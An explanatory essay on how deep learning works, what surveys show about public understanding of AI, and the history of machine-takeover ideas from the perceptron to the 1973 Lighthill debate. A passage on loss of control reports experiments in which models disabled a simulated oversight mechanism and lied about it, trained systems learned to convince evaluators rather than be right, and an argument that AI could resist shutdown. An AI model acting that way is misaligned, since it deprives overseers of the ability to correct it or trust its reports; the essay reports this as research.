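# Public understanding of deep learning and how expert talks shape the debate about AI risk

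## What are deep learning, the singularity and Skynet?

Deep learning is the method behind today's chatbots, image generators and most other systems that people now call AI. It produces a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and it finds those numbers by working through examples. Most people know deep learning only from talks, interviews, videos and news stories, where it often appears alongside the singularity and Skynet. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Skynet is the fictional military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. To judge a talk that combines these ideas, a listener needs to know roughly how deep learning works and what the other two terms mean.

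### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph or codes that stand for words. They pass through layers of small units, called neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, adds up the results, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, and sends the result to the next layer. "Deep" means that there are many layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with input from more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network for images. Its early layers may come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and its deeper layers to faces or objects, though no programmer wrote either into the network.

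Training is the search for good weights, and one step of it fits on the back of an envelope. Take the smallest possible network, a single unit with two inputs and no bending function. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the weights happen to be 0.5 and −0.25. The output is

(1 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.25) = 0

Suppose the right answer, the target, is 1. A common measure of the miss is the squared error, (target − output)², which here is 1. Now each weight has to move in whichever direction shrinks that error. Calculus supplies the direction: when a weight grows a little, the error changes at a rate of −2 × (target − output) × input. That rate, or slope, is −2 for the first weight and −4 for the second. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error, and the second weight has twice the effect because its input is twice as large. Training moves each weight against its slope by a set fraction,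 the step size. With a step size of 0.1:

first weight: 0.5 + (0.1 × 2) = 0.7

second weight: −0.25 + (0.1 × 4) = 0.15

new output: (1 × 0.7) + (2 × 0.15) = 1

The error is gone. One step was enough only because of the numbers in this example; a step size of 0.01 would have moved the output only to 0.1. The step also changed the network's output for other inputs. For the inputs 2 and 1, the output was 0.75 before the step and is 1.55 after it. If 0.75 was the right answer, correcting one example has made another wrong. Training therefore takes small steps over enormous numbers of examples, until it reaches weights that do reasonably well on most of them. In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation works out the slope for every weight, starting from the output and going back one layer at a time. When researchers say that a network "learns", they usually mean this adjustment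 of weights.

### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

A large language model is a neural network that its developers first train to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program is hard without learning a good deal of chemistry or programming. Bengio and colleagues report that this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

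The resulting model is good at continuing text but is not yet much of an assistant. When given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a quiz sheet would. Developers therefore train it further, first on instructions paired with good replies and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people choosing which of two answers they prefer, or from automatic checks of whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering, which has brought large gains in mathematics, coding and science.

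The common remark that a chatbot "just predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of pre-training. It also fits the way a chatbot produces its output, one piece at a time. But it leaves out the later training, which adjusts the weights to produce outputs that score well, whether or not they resemble anything a human has written.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes much the same sequence in its June 2026 system card (a technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The models were first trained on public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. They then went through substantial further training, intended to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, the company's document of values. Outsiders learn little beyond that outline. In *Behold Mythos!*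 (2026), the education company DeepLearning.AI listed the number of weights, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

A model on its own only returns an output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer to run programs on. The user sets a goal in ordinary language. The software carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it, repeating this until the task is finished or fails. An agent can search, buy things or build software this way with little human help.

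### In what sense nobody understands it

People write a deep learning system's training program, design its network, choose its data and decide how to score its output. Those who explain deep learning often say that nobody writes its rules, which is true only of what the system learns. A language model, for example, contains no line of code for conjugating French verbs or refusing a dangerous request. Whatever produces those behaviours is spread across weights set during training. A programmer can look for the faulty line in an ordinary program and change it, but when a model goes wrong, its developers mostly have to retrain it or put a filter around it, then test whether that worked.

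A researcher with access to a model can read every weight and follow every multiplication. But researchers lack an account of which of these numbers work together to do which job, and of what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood" and that developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that training produces.

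Some researchers work on this problem, in a field called interpretability, and have made partial progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about a change of course at Google DeepMind, shows the limits of that progress. Nanda's team had hoped to reverse-engineer models, but it no longer aims for complete understanding and now prefers narrower work that it can test on present-day systems. One of Nanda's examples came from Anthropic, where researchers were studying a Claude model's ability to recognise that it was being tested. A simple technique, steering the network's internal signals while it runs, worked better than more elaborate ones. So researchers can sometimes change a behaviour on purpose without being able to explain the whole network that produces it. "It is only mathematics" and "nobody knows how it works" can both be true, because knowing the calculations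 a network performs is not enough to understand how they combine to produce its behaviour.

### What models can do in late 2026

Text prediction now produces results well beyond what most people would guess from the phrase. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes tests of the two models, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, before their release that November. In these tests, the model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check it.

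Eleven days after that release, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof while working with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several Lean proof-checkers had confirmed every step.

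A mathematician and an AI model had worked together, but two news headlines each credited only one of them. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited the AI, while Williams' headline credited the mathematician.

An AI model can produce extraordinary results in mathematics without being as capable in other fields. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier version of the current model, did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, particularly the senior ones.

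### Superintelligence, the singularity and existential risk

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A program that outdid all mathematicians at proofs but outdid nobody at anything else would not qualify.

The singularity is an event that might come with superintelligence, which is a level of ability. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The reasoning rests on an older argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Vinge quotes. If a machine far surpassed any person at all intellectual activities, it would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

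That argument establishes a loop but says little about its speed. If every round of improvement is quicker than the last, progress runs away. If improvements get harder to find, or have to wait for experiments and new chip factories, it may flatten out. Vinge took that possibility seriously enough to describe it: hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work behind it, leaving the world with very powerful machines and no runaway. (Vinge also thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence by linking themselves to computers. In talks about AI the word usually refers to machines alone.)

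Existential risk is a broader idea, and AI is only one possible source of it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a future in which everyone survives and permanently loses any real power over what happens to them could also qualify. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible, but it doesn't meet the definition because humanity could eventually recover. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) more briefly described existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity".

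### Skynet and the argument about loss of control

In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, the American military hands control of its defence network to an AI called Skynet. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down. It responds by starting a nuclear war, then sends robots to hunt the survivors. People now use the name as shorthand for any machine takeover.

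Researchers who worry about AI use a plainer term, "loss of control", for situations in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and that the imagined outcomes range in severity up to human extinction. They argue that loss of control requires three conditions at once. The systems must be able to undermine human control. They must tend to use that ability, either because someone directs them to or because training gave them unintended goals. And people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity to do so.

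The worry about AI does not depend on machines hating people. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, still moving competently but pursuing the wrong goal. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make them right more often. Such mistakes are harmless in a game, but the worry is about a far more capable system whose goal is wrong in the same way. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running than if someone switches it off, so it could resist shutdown simply to achieve its goal.

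The argument also does not require a conscious machine. A chess program, for example, can beat a grandmaster without wanting to win. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities entirely by a system's outputs and their effects. They define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the system feels or experiences anything.

An AI agent can already affect the world a good deal without robots if it has an internet connection, a cloud-computing account and permission to run code or move money. How much damage it could do depends on what people have connected it to. An agent connected to a power grid could do more damage than one connected to a customer-service desk.

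In both the film and the argument, people entrust something critical to software, and the software resists being turned off. Researchers have produced small versions of that resistance in the laboratory. When they gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The experiment is evidence that models can behave this way, but it is weak evidence of how often they would in ordinary use, because the instruction strongly encouraged the behavior and the oversight was not real.

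Experts still disagree about where this leads. Some think even human extinction is plausible. Others reply that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by its own models as "very low", but higher than for the models it had made before that spring's Claude Mythos Preview.

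### Four kinds of claim

A talk about AI can move between different kinds of claims within a minute, and each kind needs different support.

An observed result is something people have measured or seen a system do, such as the agent going to the old location and ignoring the coin. An explanation is a claim about how or why that happened, for example that training had tied success to a place rather than to a coin. The observation can be well established while the explanation is still open to dispute, and settling the dispute may take another experiment.

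A forecast is a claim about what AI will do later, with or without a probability attached. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is a good forecast in at least one respect, because it gives dates and can turn out wrong. A scenario is a story of how events could unfold, with no claim that they will. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A scenario can be far-fetched or useless, but unlike a forecast, it makes no prediction that can be proved wrong when a date passes.

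In the subtitle of an article on the Riemann hypothesis, Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Proof-checkers such as Lean can establish that the proof is valid, but not whether it is a warning, because that depends on systems that do not exist yet.

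## What does the public think AI systems do?

Most American adults know what a chatbot is for, but far fewer can identify how it produces an answer. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults and weighted the sample to match the national population. About 30% used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. The two organisations wrote mostly about attitudes, but they published the full dataset. Mishra (2026) analysed its questions about knowledge in *How do people think AI works?*

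| Question | Answer scored as right | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Mainly play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote down rules for writing: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is it doing when it replies? | Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%; following a script of prewritten responses: 21%; passing on what a human in the background writes: 6% |
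| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

The third question matters most for anyone listening to a talk about AI. With four options, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so some of the 28% who answered correctly may have guessed. But nearly half of the respondents chose the same wrong answer, the database, so the wrong answers were not random.

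Regular chatbot users gave almost the same answers as everyone else, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% the database. Users were also no better than non-users at knowing that chatbots make things up (49% against 52%, too small a gap to mean much). This is understandable, because a chatbot takes a typed question and returns an answer, as a search engine does, and nothing on the screen shows what happened in between. In *Close encounters of the AI kind*, Rainie (2025) surveyed 500 American users in January 2025 and found that two-thirds used chatbots like search engines. Almost a quarter said they had made a significant mistake by relying on one.

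A larger survey a year later had similar results. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, researchers asked 5,154 US adults in July 2026 to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%, while random guessing would average 50% if respondents had to mark every statement as accurate or inaccurate. Daily users averaged 49%, but 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Co-author Katherine Ognyanova concluded that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. A single survey can't rule out another explanation, that confident people may be more likely to start using AI.

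### Is "guessing the next word" the right answer?

The answer key should also be checked, because next-word prediction leaves out a model's later training and its tools. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists first the idea that they are "just next-token predictors" (a token is a word or piece of a word). Lin accepts the phrase as a description of the mechanism, but not as a full account of the product people use.

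One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, a language model that researchers connected to the online databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Lin writes that this changed the system but left the predictor unchanged. On a test of questions about genes, GeneGPT scored 0.83 out of 1, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

This example also complicates the survey, because GeneGPT does look things up in a database, as does any chatbot that searches the web before replying. Someone who uses one of these every day and ticks "looking up the exact answer" is partly right. But "exact" is still wrong, because the model composes the reply and can garble what it found or write a confident answer when it found nothing. Lin lists the idea of a giant lookup table as another misconception, since most output recombines patterns from many sources, but grants that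 models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, especially famous ones and boilerplate.

Some of the other "wrong" answers are also partly true. People do write example answers for the later training. Lin describes filters in the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, that interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A user who ran into those filters could reasonably conclude that somebody had scripted the response.

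The 45% is therefore a weaker finding than it looks. It is the share of people who chose retrieval over generation when they could pick only one. The question about hallucinations is probably a better practical test, because users most need to know that a fluent answer may have no basis. About half of the public answered it correctly.

### What comes to mind first

In February 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, report that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Eight percent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Seven percent named images or videos, 6% generative AI or language models, and 3% search engines.

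A minority of people associate AI with film robots, far fewer than associate it with chatbots. But Pew asked only for the first technology that came to mind. Someone who answers "ChatGPT" may still picture Skynet when a speaker talks about 2040, and Pew's question would not measure that.

The share of Americans who said they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. The 2026 figure is not strictly comparable with earlier ones because Pew dropped a short introduction from the question that year. People can hear a lot about AI without reading much about it. In *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of Pew panel members' browsing and found that only 8% visited a news article that dealt with AI in any depth.

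In Pew's February survey, 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, Good Morning America reported. They were less pessimistic about AI's effect on them personally, with 31% expecting it to be negative and 23% positive. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too fast, and about half used chatbots. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) adds that 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted the companies.

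A different question can reverse that balance. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 45% of US adults surveyed in June said AI in science and technology makes life better, and 35% said worse. Pew asked about society two decades from now, while Wisconsin asked about life now and mentioned science, so a person could consistently answer "negative" to the first question and "better" to the second.

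Many people are both enthusiastic and concerned about language models. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 and found that 77% were enthusiastic about the potential benefits of language models and 70% were concerned about the risks. Because these figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of the sample must have been both. The sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable with technology. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies; 59% had a university degree, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good.

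Use is climbing elsewhere as well. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, where the proportion of people who had ever used a system such as ChatGPT rose from 40% to 61% in a year. But the British and six-country figures cover use, trust and feeling, so they don't show how many people in France or Japan think a chatbot reads from a database. Searchlight's 45% applies only to Americans.

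### "AI is like ..."

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...", which, unlike a multiple-choice question, let them answer without first seeing a list of ideas. They recruited about 1,000 people a month on Prolific, over 12 months of data collection between May 2023 and August 2024, and told them that accuracy was not the point. After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

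No single type of answer dominated. Tools (such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife) and brains each accounted for about 10% of the answers, followed by search engines at 9%, assistants and robots at 8% each, and computers at 7%. Libraries and encyclopedias together made up 5%, and genies, mirrors and children 4% each. One respondent wrote that AI works "as if google pretended to be a human".

Search engines and libraries together make up 14%, far below the 45% who chose the database from Searchlight's list. The two studies used different questions at different times, but the gap suggests that many people guess "database" when asked how AI works, rather than already thinking of it that way. The type closest to how these models produce text, which the researchers called a "synthesizer" because it combines elements into something new, made up only 3%, and its share was falling.

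The metaphors became more human over the period. Cheng and colleagues measured this by using a language model to test whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". By this measure, human-like metaphors increased by 34%. Warmth, which the team scored by how close each metaphor's wording was to words such as "friendly" or "kind", rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Metaphors of AI as a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, as did robot metaphors, while computer and search engine metaphors became less common.

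A person who compares a chatbot to a teacher may mean only that it explains things, without believing that it has a mind. The metaphors people used were associated with how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust between people, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised that to 21%, leaving most of it unexplained. The metaphors may influence trust, but people who already trust AI may also choose friendlier comparisons.

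Teenagers make similar comparisons. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, pupils likened generative AI to a friend because it is always there, and to a psychologist because it analyses what they tell it.

Later accounts of results like these can differ from the original findings. AIhub's *Review of “Exploring metaphors of AI”* (2025), which describes a workshop where Cheng presented the study, lists tool, brain and thief as the predominant metaphors. In the study, only 57 of nearly 12,000 participants compared AI to a thief.

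### What someone would conclude from each picture

The pollsters did not trace how respondents got from their picture of AI to a view about its dangers, so what follows is inference about how a person who takes one such picture seriously would reason.

If AI were a database, a wrong answer would come from a wrong or outdated entry, which whoever maintains the records could correct. If no entry existed, the system should return nothing. This second expectation does the most harm, because a language model asked for something that doesn't exist may well make it up. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, the citations to earlier cases turned out to be AI fabrications. A legal database might return the wrong case, but it would not invent one. Loss of control also barely makes sense if AI is seen as a database. A database cannot resist anyone, so a speaker who warns that AI could avoid being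 switched off will sound confused.

People who think programmers wrote an AI system's rules will blame every failure on a programmer. If a chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision, they will assume that a programmer told it to or forgot to forbid it. This makes bad behaviour look deliberate when it may be a side effect of training that nobody intended. It also makes the problem seem easy to fix by adding a rule against harming people. What a model has learned is not a list of rules that companies could add to, but a listener who doesn't know this will wonder why they don't just add one, and may decide that they are either lazy or lying.

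When people picture AI as the robot from films, they tend to blame the machine rather than the company. Tania Duarte of Better Images of AI, a project that offers alternatives to stock pictures of glowing brains and cyborgs, argued at the workshop covered by AIhub that such images remove the responsibility of the people who build the technology. A tribunal considered the issue in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information. As Lin recounts, the tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility.

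Picturing AI as a robot makes loss of control easy to imagine, but it leads people to look for the wrong evidence. The researchers' argument about loss of control doesn't depend on an AI having a body or feelings. Yet someone who has learned from films what a takeover looks like will watch for a metal body, a moment of awakening or signs of hatred. That person may dismiss the whole subject as a film plot because a polite assistant on a phone shows none of these, or may think the awakening has begun when a chatbot says it is lonely.

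Even the "right" answer, that AI guesses words, can mislead. Someone who thinks that is all AI does may find it hard to see how it could delete a company's files, which it can do when software carries out the commands it writes. On policy, Lin similarly argues that people who treat models as parrots understate the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse, while people who treat them as near-persons get drawn into premature arguments about AI rights.

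Mishra suspects that people who think AI looks up verified facts will trust it too much. Polls provide a rough check on this inference, and they show that most Americans report limited trust in AI even though 45% chose the database. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March how often they could trust AI-generated information, 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever, and 21% said most or almost all of the time. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from that summer, 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. These results don't refute Mishra, because different people answered each poll and the trusting fifth could be mostly people who picture a database. But they do show that many Americans are wary of chatbots without knowing how they work.

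Noticing a chatbot's errors may make people warier of it than any theory of how it works. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that, among people in Britain who use AI to gather facts, 21% of those who often noticed made-up answers gave chatbots at least six out of ten for trustworthiness, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never noticed any. Trust could also affect how many errors people notice, since those who trust a chatbot have less reason to check its answers and will catch fewer mistakes.

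### Does knowing more bring more worry?

Research does not firmly show whether understanding AI would calm people or alarm them, in part because different studies measure different feelings. Many speakers assume one or the other in their talks about AI.

How often people use AI seems to have little to do with how much they worry about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. But use is a poor measure of knowledge, as responses to the survey's 12 statements showed.

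Knowledge of AI is linked more clearly to people's views, and those who know more tend to be more cautious. Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed Americans about AI that matches or exceeds human experts. Majorities thought the benefits were good reasons to develop it and the risks were good reasons not to. People who scored high on a test of AI knowledge were more likely than others to call the risks good reasons not to develop it. The institute has an interest in that result, and people who gave that answer may still think the benefits outweigh the risks.

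Age differences similarly hint that better-informed groups are more pessimistic about AI. In the Searchlight data, members of Generation Z were the most likely to know that AI learns to write from huge amounts of text, while older people leaned towards the view that it follows rules written by programmers. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. But the better-informed young people are not necessarily the pessimistic ones, and young people have other reasons for concern, such as finding a first job.

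The most thorough work on this question measures willingness to use AI rather than worry about it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports four surveys in which people expected those who know more about AI to be keener on it. But in cross-country data and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. A sense of magic accounted for this, as people with less knowledge were more likely to feel awe when AI did something that seems to require a human, such as writing a poem. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was did not account for it, nor did fear of its effect on humanity.

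The effect depended on the task, and the pattern changed for jobs that don't seem to require distinctly human qualities. It is also consistent with the other findings, since a person may find AI magical, use it eagerly and still fear where it is heading. An explanation that makes AI seem less magical could leave that fear unchanged. Longoni and the two co-authors suggested that companies may benefit from marketing to people who know less about AI, and warned that "efforts to demystify AI may inadvertently reduce its appeal".

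## How did takeover stories become attached to neural networks?

Stories of machines taking over are older than neural networks, and for decades the two were mostly unrelated. Warnings of a takeover were usually about computers in general, while people who promoted neural networks promised useful machines. The two became linked in public discussion after 2012, once neural networks had begun to beat other methods and "AI" had come to mean mostly neural networks.

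*Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes a 1951 BBC radio talk in which Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He was talking about digital computers in general, and he called the prospect remote, though not "astronomically remote".

### The perceptron and its press, 1958

On 7 July 1958, the US Navy showed reporters in Washington the perceptron, an early neural network whose development it was funding. Frank Rosenblatt, a 29-year-old psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had invented it. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to Visionary Marketing (2024), a marketing blog, the story also said that perceptrons might be "fired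 to the planets as mechanical space explorers".

The demonstration was much more modest. Nobody had built a perceptron yet, so a large IBM computer simulated one. It read cards with a square on either the left or the right, and for the first fifty trials it did not distinguish between them. Then it began to answer "Q" for left and "O" for right. Rosenblatt told the Times that he could explain why only in highly technical terms, but that the machine had undergone a "self-induced change in the wiring diagram".

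The idea behind that phrase is simple. A perceptron works like the single unit in the worked example earlier, except that it answers "left" if the weighted total is above zero and "right" if not. In the simplest version of the training, someone tells it when it gets a card wrong. If the square was on the left, it adds that card's inputs to its weights, and if the square was on the right, it subtracts them. Suppose it has two light sensors, one on each side, which read 1 where there is a square and 0 where there isn't, and both weights start at 0. A left-hand card gives the inputs 1 and 0. The total is 0, so the perceptron wrongly answers "right". Adding the inputs makes the weights 1 and 0. A left-hand card now gives a total of 1 and a right-hand card gives 0, so both answers are correct. The Navy's version had many more inputs and needed many more cards, but the hardest task reporters saw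 it do was telling left from right.

Much of the rest came from Rosenblatt himself rather than the newspapers. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) introduced a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". He began by saying that machines with human qualities had long been a favourite subject of science fiction, and wrote that the world was about to witness the birth of one. On 13 July the Times ran a second story headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The machine Rosenblatt eventually built filled a room and had a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

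The Times reported that the Navy was looking forward to a machine that could reproduce itself and know it existed, abilities that could also belong to a film villain. The technology did include something new, a program that improved by adjusting its own weights, but walking, talking and consciousness were only predictions.

Neural networks then fell out of favour. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a network with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The usual history is that this exposed neural networks as a dead end. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the dispute, argues that this version became the official one because a rival approach, symbolic AI, had won the resources and the authority. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules and the program reasons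 with them. Most AI researchers worked on this approach for roughly the next two decades.

### Good's intelligence explosion, 1965

The argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The argument does not depend on how the machines work, and would apply equally well to a very good symbolic program.

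Good thought the first "ultraintelligent" machine would probably "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", and he assumed this throughout to keep his discussion specific. His reasons came from comparing brains with computers. The human cortex, he wrote, has about five billion neurons, all working at once. Computers might become a million times faster than the brain at each step, but they did so few things at the same time that he doubted speed alone would make up the difference. He imagined artificial neurons joined by tiny radio transmitters, with the accuracy of the tuning serving as the strength of each connection. The machine would learn by reinforcement, and its instructor would teach it rather as one teaches a child. It would also need to be very good at ordinary language. These guesses about engineering, made in the early 1960s, have held up well, except for the radio transmitters.

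Good was also more hopeful than later uses of his argument suggest. He opened by writing that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. He attached a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and allowed that the human race might become redundant. He found it curious that people seldom made the point outside science fiction. Stanley Kubrick soon hired him as an adviser for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer kills most of the crew.

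### Experts discuss a takeover, 1972

AI researchers were themselves discussing a takeover by 1972. That June, ten men, most of them in AI research, met at Lake Como in Italy to consider the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, had put Good's paper on the reading list. He asked each participant in a questionnaire whether, among other things, the risk of an ultimate "take-over" was significant. The group's list of dangers included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", help for political megalomaniacs, and cut-throat international competition.

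The group decided to do very little about it. John McCarthy, who had helped found the field, said it was "too early to speculate", and the group asked for more time in a statement they all signed. They proposed addressing loss of control with more research on programs that could understand other programs.

Michie also published responses to the same survey from 67 British and American computer scientists. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that about half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Almost all thought that human-level machines were more than twenty years away.

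These people had symbolic machines in mind. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), the article that reported the survey, describes programs that search through possible moves in a game and robots that use logic to work out how to push boxes between rooms. Powell points out that the harms the group predicted came later through neural networks, a method they had not considered. For example, the fear about systems nobody can understand fits neural networks better than the hand-written rules it was about.

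### The Lighthill debate, 1973

Britain's best-known public argument about AI in those years was over whether it worked at all. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's research, had asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside AI, to survey the field. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) divides the work into three categories. He approved, with reservations, of advanced automation and of computer models of the brain. He criticized the third category, which he called "building robots" and which was supposed to link the other two. He found progress there so poor that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

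Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid multiplication of possibilities as a problem grows. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, a program that looks three moves ahead for both sides faces 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Looking one more move ahead for each side raises that to about 656 billion. Faster computers barely help, and Lighthill argued that programs had succeeded only where people had built in detailed human knowledge of the task. He also quoted letters from respected scientists who expected machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence by 2000, alongside earlier predictions that had failed.

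Lighthill said little about neural networks. He put them under brain research, as models of parts such as the cerebellum, and treated them fairly kindly. He also reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a broad system that could learn from a large store of knowledge. That prediction was about right.

The BBC broadcast a debate on the report in June 1973, according to the University of Edinburgh's archive page, AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017). The programme notes, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, list the Royal Institution in London as the venue and Sir George Porter as chairman. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory spoke against Lighthill. Maize's *How to fail and be successful* compares the programme to a court drama, with Lighthill at a lectern on a raised platform and his three opponents seated below.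 In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their uses and from how brains carry them out, and complained that Lighthill had not recognised this as a position to refute.

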